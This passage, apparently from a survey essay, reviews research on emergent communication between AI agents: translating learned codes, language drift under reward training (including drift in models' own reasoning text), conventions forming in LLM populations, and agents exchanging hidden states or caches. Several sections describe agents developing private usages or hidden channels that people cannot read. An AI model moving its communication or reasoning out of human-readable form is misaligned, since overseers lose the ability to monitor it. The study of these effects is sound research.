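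Andreas and colleagues proved that if the average divergence is at most D and rewards lie between 0 and 1, a rational listener loses at most √(2D) in expected reward by relying on the translation. If D is 0.02, for example, the loss is at most 0.2. If D is above 0.5, the bound is no longer useful because it exceeds 1, the largest possible loss.

They tested the method on a game in which two cars that can't see each other have to avoid a collision. The listener read a translated message and guessed which of two situations the speaker had been in:

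| Speaker and listener | Random phrase | Most likely phrase | Matching beliefs | Listener's own language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent to simulated human | 50% | 45% | 57% | 77% |
| Human to agent | 50% | 45% | 61% | 85% |

Matching beliefs was better than the alternatives, but 57 per cent is only slightly better than a coin toss. The listener in the first row was a statistical model that agreed with real people 77 per cent of the time. The method did better in simpler games about colours and birds. It can choose only from phrases that people used while playing, so it cannot translate an idea that they never expressed.

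Levy, Paradise and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Translation of Emergent Communication*, instead used unsupervised machine translation, which learns from separate collections of text in each language. Such systems typically translate a sentence into the other language and back, then correct any differences from the original. They found that codes were easier to translate when the agents had to communicate about a wider variety of things. According to *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025), this happened in games where the images came from different categories. When the task was difficult but the images varied little, the codes were harder to interpret, though still translatable. But a round trip can't guarantee a correct translation, because the system could swap two words and then swap them back, as in Denamganaï's example of "trademark" and "copyright".

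### Finding rules automatically

Vanderplaetse, Siebert and Dupont (2026), in *Automated Semantic Rules Detection (ASRD) for Emergent Communication Interpretation*, look for regularities in the messages without translating them. Their algorithm, published in January 2026, has four steps:

1. Group the messages by some property of the image, such as its shape.
2. In each group, find positions where every message has the same symbol.
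3. If several positions vary together, treat them as one pattern.
4. Discard positions where the symbol is the same in all groups.

Vanderplaetse and colleagues applied a pattern-finding algorithm to messages from ten senders trained on drawings of two shapes and ten trained on photographs of people, animals and round objects. In one version with the drawings, seven of the ten message positions never changed. In the other three, the algorithm found patterns for some particular shapes and for whether the shapes were filled, but none for how they were arranged. The researchers concluded that the messages did not convey the arrangement.

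This doesn't follow, as code 2 in the earlier example shows. Both messages for squares end in c, so the algorithm would find the shape. The messages for red objects are ac and bd, which have no symbol in common in any position, so it would find nothing for colour, even though the messages identify the colour perfectly. A person could add the property "red square or blue circle" to the list, but would have to suspect the rule first. A single exception in a group is also enough to hide a pattern.

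With the photographs, the receivers chose the right image about 95 per cent of the time, but topographic similarity was close to zero. The algorithm found between 12 and 25 rules per sender. For one sender, each rule matched an entire sequence of symbols to a single value, such as "skateboarding". Vanderplaetse and colleagues acknowledge that the algorithm struggles with codes like this, which resemble a list of names more than a grammar. It also examines only the sender's side, so researchers need an intervention to confirm that the receiver follows the rules.

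### What makes a code easier to read?

With Vanderplaetse and colleagues' drawings, the results depended partly on how the sender's network processed images. When the network averaged image features over the whole picture, topographic similarity was 0.13 and the algorithm found six rules. Keeping the features for each part of the picture separate raised similarity to 0.22 and the number of rules to eight. Also changing the starting weights raised them to 0.24 and ten. None of these changes helped with the photographs.

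Lowe and colleagues showed that using separate networks for messages and actions removes one source of false readings. A channel with more capacity may encourage agents to use the messages they receive. In *Learning Emergent Discrete Message Communication for Cooperative Reinforcement Learning* (2021), a classifier predicted agents' actions from incoming messages more accurately when the channel had more capacity. Continuous messages gave the best predictions, closely followed by strings of bits. But a classifier could also predict the actions of a receiver that ignores messages and brakes when it sees a red light, if the messages also indicate the light's color. Even when a receiver does use the messages, people may not be able to interpret them.

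Agents from separate training runs usually develop different codes, so people may have to interpret each run's code from scratch. A simple table for converting one code to another may not help. *Emergence, Not Bandwidth* describes 25 runs whose codes all worked well, but no relabelling of the signals came close to letting agents from different runs communicate successfully.

The effect of compositionality on human readers is still mostly conjecture. Chaabouni and colleagues say that compositional codes are certainly easier for people to read, but they base this on their own trouble reading non-compositional ones, and their experiments tested only neural networks. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* attributes the opacity of learned codes to training for efficiency, which favours short, compressed messages. Kottur and colleagues' results suggest the opposite, since their agents' code became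 readable only when the agents had very few symbols. Limiting symbols may not work in larger games, however. In Chaabouni and colleagues' larger worlds, agents learned successfully only when there were more possible messages than things to describe, and even the smallest channels that worked had on average about six times as many.

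## What changes when the agents already have a language?

Agents built on pretrained language models start with a convention they learned from human text. Feedback no longer has to create one, so the signal redundancy problem matters much less. The open question is whether training preserves that convention.

### How reward can change what words mean

A reward for success depends on whether the sender and receiver use words in the same way as each other, not on whether anyone else does. When a pretrained agent's language moves away from ordinary usage during further training, this is called language drift.

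The two-state game shows when this can happen. Let ½ + ε be the probability that the sender uses the ordinary signal and ½ + δ the probability that the receiver reads it in the ordinary way, so the success rate is again ½ + 2εδ. Suppose the sender leans slightly towards ordinary usage (ε = 0.1) but the receiver has learned a wrong reading (δ = −0.3). The success rate is 0.44. Gradient updates change ε in proportion to δ, and δ in proportion to ε. The sum ε + δ starts at −0.2 and so becomes more negative, while the difference between ε and δ shrinks, and the agents end up with the reversed code. If the sender had started at ε = 0.4, the sum would have been positive and the receiver would have relearned the ordinary meaning, because reward strengthens whichever code the two agents are jointly closer to.

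*Multitasking Inhibits Semantic Drift* (2021) analyses a two-state game of this kind and argues that training the agents on several tasks at once makes drift less likely.

### Early measurements

In *Deal or No Deal?*, Mike Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) trained networks to negotiate in English. Two agents had to divide a few books, hats and balls, and neither knew what the items were worth to the other. The networks first learned to imitate 5,808 negotiations between people, then learned from a reward based on the value of the items they obtained. When both agents learned from this reward, their messages diverged from human language. The researchers therefore kept one agent fixed and trained the other on human dialogues after every four reward updates.

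Even so, the agent's perplexity on human messages, roughly the number of words it was choosing between at each point, rose from 5.47 to 5.86. Lewis and colleagues note that this could reflect different bargaining decisions instead of worse English. Against its training partner, the agent averaged 7.1 points to the partner's 4.2. Against people it averaged 4.3, less than the purely imitative agent's 4.7, because it reached a deal in only 67 per cent of negotiations, compared with the imitative agent's 77 per cent. Much of what it had learned evidently suited one particular partner.

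Lee, Cho and Kiela (2019), in *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding*, designed a game in which they could measure drift directly. One agent translated French picture captions into English, and a second translated that English into German. Both had already learned to translate by training on a collection of talks. In the game, the first agent learned through REINFORCE, with a reward based on the probability that the second gave to the correct German caption. The basic version of the game did not check the English.

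The table gives BLEU scores, which measure overlap with a reference translation on a scale from 0 to 100. The first column of scores shows how good the English was, and the second shows how well the pair communicated.

| Training | French to English | French to German, through English |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond pretraining | 27.18 | 16.30 |
| Only the second agent learns | 27.18 | 22.37 |
| Both learn, from the task alone | 12.38 | 24.51 |
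| Plus a reward for matching the picture | 14.20 | 26.23 |
| Plus a reward for likely English | 21.63 | 26.88 |
| Plus both rewards | 23.65 | 27.87 |

Training on the task alone cut the English score by more than half and raised the German score by 8.21 points. But letting the second agent adapt to captions could provide 6.07 of those points without any drift. Adding the constraints improved both the English and the German, so drift was not necessary for success in this game.

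The reward for likely English came from a separate language model, which scored sentences only on plausibility. In an example from Lee and colleagues, a sender could therefore convey "2 elephants and 1 lion" by writing that democracy is a political system. The picture reward counters this because it depends on whether the English fits the image. When the separate language model was trained on picture captions, the two rewards together brought the English score back to 26.24, close to where it started.

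Agents usually drift only partly from the language they start with. In *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning* (2020), agents began a Lewis game with about 65 per cent of the intended language. Ordinary training improved their use of that language, and improved their success at the game more. Agents that started from scratch ended with almost none of the intended language and did slightly worse on new items.

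A pair of agents can also drift in how they use words while their sentences stay grammatical. *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language* (2020) calls this pragmatic drift and describes it as the most severe kind. Its remedy is to let a pretrained model write several candidate messages and use reward only to learn which one to send. This gave the best results with human listeners, but it can't help if none of the candidates suits the situation.

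### Drift in current models

The most direct recent evidence concerns text that a model writes for itself. Developers now train language models by rewarding correct final answers, and the models write out their reasoning before answering, so each model is both sender and receiver of that text. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, prove that this kind of reward does not limit how far the reasoning can drift from human language, whereas training on a fixed set of worked examples does.

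They also prove that any limit on drift lowers the highest reward a model can reach. But their measure of drift covers the answers as well as the reasoning, so a model can drift just by answering more accurately than people do. Suppose people answer a question correctly 60 per cent of the time. A model that answers correctly 99 per cent of the time has drifted by 1.18 on this measure (the Kullback-Leibler divergence from people to the model), and one that is correct 99.99 per cent of the time has drifted by 3.01, even if neither uses any odd wording. Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that the drift can lie entirely in the answers, but still count it as language drift. The theorem also doesn't settle what happens in practice, since Lee and colleagues' constrained translators did better than the unconstrained ones.

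The experiments are more informative. Sullivan and Koller trained three small models on school mathematics problems, five times with reward and five times with worked examples. Other language models then read part of each solution, without the question, and guessed the answer it was leading to. A negative score means that readers found the reward-trained model harder to follow than the one trained on examples:

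| Model | Outside readers | Readers from other runs with the same training |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | −0.24 | −0.17 |
| Gemma | −0.17 | −0.09 |
| Qwen | 0.02 | 0.56 |

Qwen could already solve many of the problems, and about two-thirds of its improvement came from learning to stop after giving an answer. Llama and Gemma had to learn something new, which fits Sullivan and Koller's hypothesis that drift accompanies new behaviour. The evidence for this is limited to three models and one set of problems, and the comparison models had learned to imitate human solutions, which should make their text easy to follow. The last column does not establish Sullivan and Koller's other conclusion, that each run drifts in its own direction. Text that is hard for everyone to follow would produce the same result, and readers from the other reward-trained runs had a slightly smaller disadvantage than outside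 readers.

Natural language autoencoders are closer to the translation game, because the writer's reward depends on how well a second model, the reader, can use its English. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) describes a penalty that also keeps the writer close to its initial style. Denamganaï tested two of these systems for private conventions by substituting a reader that had not trained with the writer. The substitute did as well as the original reader in one system but worse on some tests in the other, so the second system's writer had developed usages that an outsider would miss. In an artificial test with known facts, *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) found that pairs trained together consistently came to depend on false wording. A style penalty, like the reward for likely English, can keep sentences fluent even when they are false.

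Two other proposals change what the agents learn from. *Learning to Refer from Estimated Listener Gaze* (2026) trained speakers on estimates of where a listener looks while working out what a phrase refers to. These speakers chose much better descriptions than speakers trained only on whether the listener succeeded. *Verifiable Semantics for Agent-to-Agent Communication* (2026) has agents apply terms to the same events, then limits them to the terms they agree on closely enough. It repeats the tests to catch drift. The method reduced disagreement between fine-tuned language models by 51 per cent.

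### New conventions among language models

Agents that share English can still lack a convention for something in particular, such as which of ten letters to choose. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, studied this in populations of language models, and *Science Advances* published the work in 2025. Most of their populations had 24 agents, all copies of one model. A round goes like this:

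1. The program picks two agents at random and gives each of them ten letters in a random order.
2. Each agent picks a letter without knowing the other's choice.
3. Both agents gain 100 points if the letters match and lose 50 if they don't.
4. Each agent's prompt then records its own letter, its partner's letter, the result and its score, and keeps this record for the agent's last five interactions.

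The prompt explains the payoffs but mentions only two players, so the agents have no reason to aim for agreement across the population. Even so, populations of Llama 3, Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had settled on one letter by round 15, while the older Llama 2 took longer. A round here is long enough for the whole population to play. Populations of up to 200 agents also reached consensus in a similar number of rounds.

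Some letters became the convention more often than others, even in models with no measurable preference at the start. When the only letters were Q and M, Llama 3.1 chose M 50.8 per cent of the time in its first interaction, statistically indistinguishable from half, and 56.3 per cent of the time in its third. This preference arose from how it treated mixed experience. An agent that had succeeded with M and then met a partner using Q stayed with M 16 per cent of the time. In the reverse case, it stayed with Q only 6 per cent of the time. Flint Ashery and colleagues call this preference a collective bias. Testing a single agent without a history would not reveal it.

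A convention was also easier to overturn if it used the less favoured letter. Between 2 and 67 per cent of agents had to stick to the alternative before the rest switched, depending on the model and the letter.

### How spontaneous is this?

The agents learn their partner's choice after every interaction, which is equivalent to corrective feedback. With only two letters, this adds nothing to knowing whether their choices matched, but with ten it supplies up to log₂ 9 = 3.17 more bits after a mismatch.

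In their second interaction, Llama 3.1 agents kept their letter 99.4 per cent of the time after a success and switched to their partner's 97.3 per cent of the time after a failure. If agents always did this, they would not reach a consensus, because a mismatched pair would swap letters and the number of agents using each letter would never change. Agreement must come from the exceptions and from how the models respond to longer histories.

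The later *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2025) defines an emergent convention as one that arises from local interactions without a central institution. Their result fits that definition, but it is not evidence that communication can arise from nothing, because the agents read the rules in English and see each other's choices. The letters also don't refer to anything. Choosing the same letter is like driving on the same side of the road, where drivers can see which side others use without anyone conveying a meaning. The redundancy objection therefore hardly applies to this result.

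Barrie and Törnberg (2025) raise a different objection in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*. They showed the instructions to 14 models and found that most recognised a coordination game and knew that repeating a successful choice was a good move. The populations might therefore be reproducing textbook results. Flint Ashery and colleagues reply that the models all thought they were facing a single opponent, and that sticking rigidly to the first successful letter would have prevented agreement across the population. This is a good answer to the idea that the models follow a script for the whole population, but it doesn't show that they worked out how to coordinate without help from their training. I see no way that models trained on so much human text could show this.

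Small details of the set-up also affect how readily agents agree. In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, Bin Tareaf (2026) ran a similar game in which every agent saw the ten names in the same order. The agents seemed to agree because they shared a preference among the names, with hardly any negotiation. When each agent saw the names in its own order, seven of eight models took one and a half to two and a half times longer to agree, and the eighth no longer agreed reliably. Flint Ashery and colleagues had randomised the order from the start, so this problem does not affect their results.

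Larger populations make the outcome more predictable. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) gave agents pairs of words and used the models' measured responses to simulate populations of many sizes. Above a certain size, every population that reached agreement chose the same word. That size was 2 for one pair of words with Llama and about 10,000 for another with Qwen. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) argues that such a regularity is no longer a norm, because repeating the experiment never produces a different result. Lewis's definition is more lenient, since it requires only that another word would have worked as well. But if the models' shared training determines which word wins, the population isn't really choosing between them. *Who Is the Influencer?* (2026) reports that when a population mixes models,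 the stronger model's choice prevails.

### Agreement without reward

Language models can agree on a name without any reward. In *When Is Collective Intelligence a Lottery?*, Tanaka (2026) had GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 4.5 agents name one fixed object. A speaker produced a label and the listener added it to its memory. The populations converged on a label even though there was no reward and no right answer.

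Tanaka's explanation is that speakers sample each label at random from their label probabilities. In his model, a listener with label probabilities x moves to (1 − α)x + αy after hearing label y, where α is how strongly it adapts. If speakers could transmit their full probabilities, a population that started out undecided would stay undecided. Because they must pick one label, chance puts some label slightly ahead, and later speakers then repeat that label. The number of interactions needed to reach agreement grows roughly with the square of the population, so doubling the population roughly doubles the turns each agent needs. Flint Ashery and colleagues saw no such slowdown in their game with payoffs, though the two experiments differ in other ways too.

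This comes close to what Blythe and Fisch suggested Transformers could do, but it leaves out the difficult part, which is telling meanings apart. There is only one object, so the listener always knows the topic, and a population that used a single name for everything would pass the test.

*From Signals to Structure* (2026) gave language models the harder task of inventing a code for several objects from arbitrary signals. The models succeeded, but they already had words for the objects' features, so they were attaching new signals to familiar meanings. Memory made a large difference. Agents that kept a private notebook benefited from spare signals, while those without one did worse once there were more signals than their recent history could cover.

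### Exchanging hidden states instead of text

Text is a narrow channel for a language model. One item from a vocabulary of 128,000 words and word parts carries at most 17 bits, while a hidden state of 4,096 16-bit numbers takes up 65,536 bits. The sender also has to write its message one item at a time, and the receiver must process it again from the beginning. Several recent systems skip these steps by sending hidden states or key-value caches instead.

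The simplest case is two copies of the same model. *Agent Primitives* (2026) joins the sender's cache to the receiver's at every layer and renumbers the positions. The receiver then continues as if it had processed the sender's text itself. *KVMARK* (2026) describes a system called LatentMAS that also passes the full cache. The copies need no training to use each other's caches because they share all their parameters.

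Different models need a translator between them. In *See What I See, Know What I Think* (2026), a learned transformation makes the sender's cache usable by the receiver. The system in *From Recursion to Convolution* (2026) converts hidden states into the vectors that the receiver normally gets for words. The language models need not change. For example, *Dual-Cache Latent Space Communication between Heterogeneous Language Models* (2026) links two frozen models by learning what to write into the receiver's cache.

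*Latent Cache Flow* (Rossi, Raghunath and Wu, 2026) improves on an earlier translator, Cache-to-Cache, which requires both models to have the same text and is therefore unsuitable for agents with different information. The new translator sends a summary of what the receiver lacks. In early experiments with different texts, it was 8.5 times faster than communicating in words, and it raised the share of exactly correct answers by 23 per cent and a more lenient score by 7.5 per cent. When the models shared a text, a 13-megabyte version could be more accurate than the 956-megabyte Cache-to-Cache.

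The speed gains are easier to believe than the gains in accuracy. *Augment the Cache, Replace the Activation* (2026) cites a controlled comparison by Wenzel (2026) in which hidden states matched text but never did better. *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?* (2026) also points out that an improvement doesn't show that the receiver used the content of a message. Gazzaev and colleagues checked whether it did by swapping messages and by sending the receiver zeros, random numbers of similar size, or its own message.

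*When Does Latent Communication Pay?* (2026) applied similar tests to relayed caches in five models. When the receiver needed information that only the sender had, replacing the cache with one from another example removed nearly all the benefit. When the receiver could manage without it, the cache's content made little or no detectable difference. One would expect these results from the redundancy argument.

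Agents can communicate faster by sending caches instead of text, but this makes their messages harder for people to read. A reader can begin to interpret even drifted English, while a cache is a large block of numbers that only a particular model can interpret. *HyLaT* (2026) tries to keep some of the speed and readability by giving agents a text channel alongside the hidden one. Each agent first learns on its own to use both channels, and then the agents learn together to interpret each other's messages. People can read the text, but it doesn't show them what the agents sent through the hidden channel.

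Hidden states are also less widely shared than words. *Augment the Cache, Replace the Activation* notes that text is the only representation that all models have in common. Ten different models can communicate in English without translators, but exchanging hidden states could take 90 separate translators, one for each direction between each pair.
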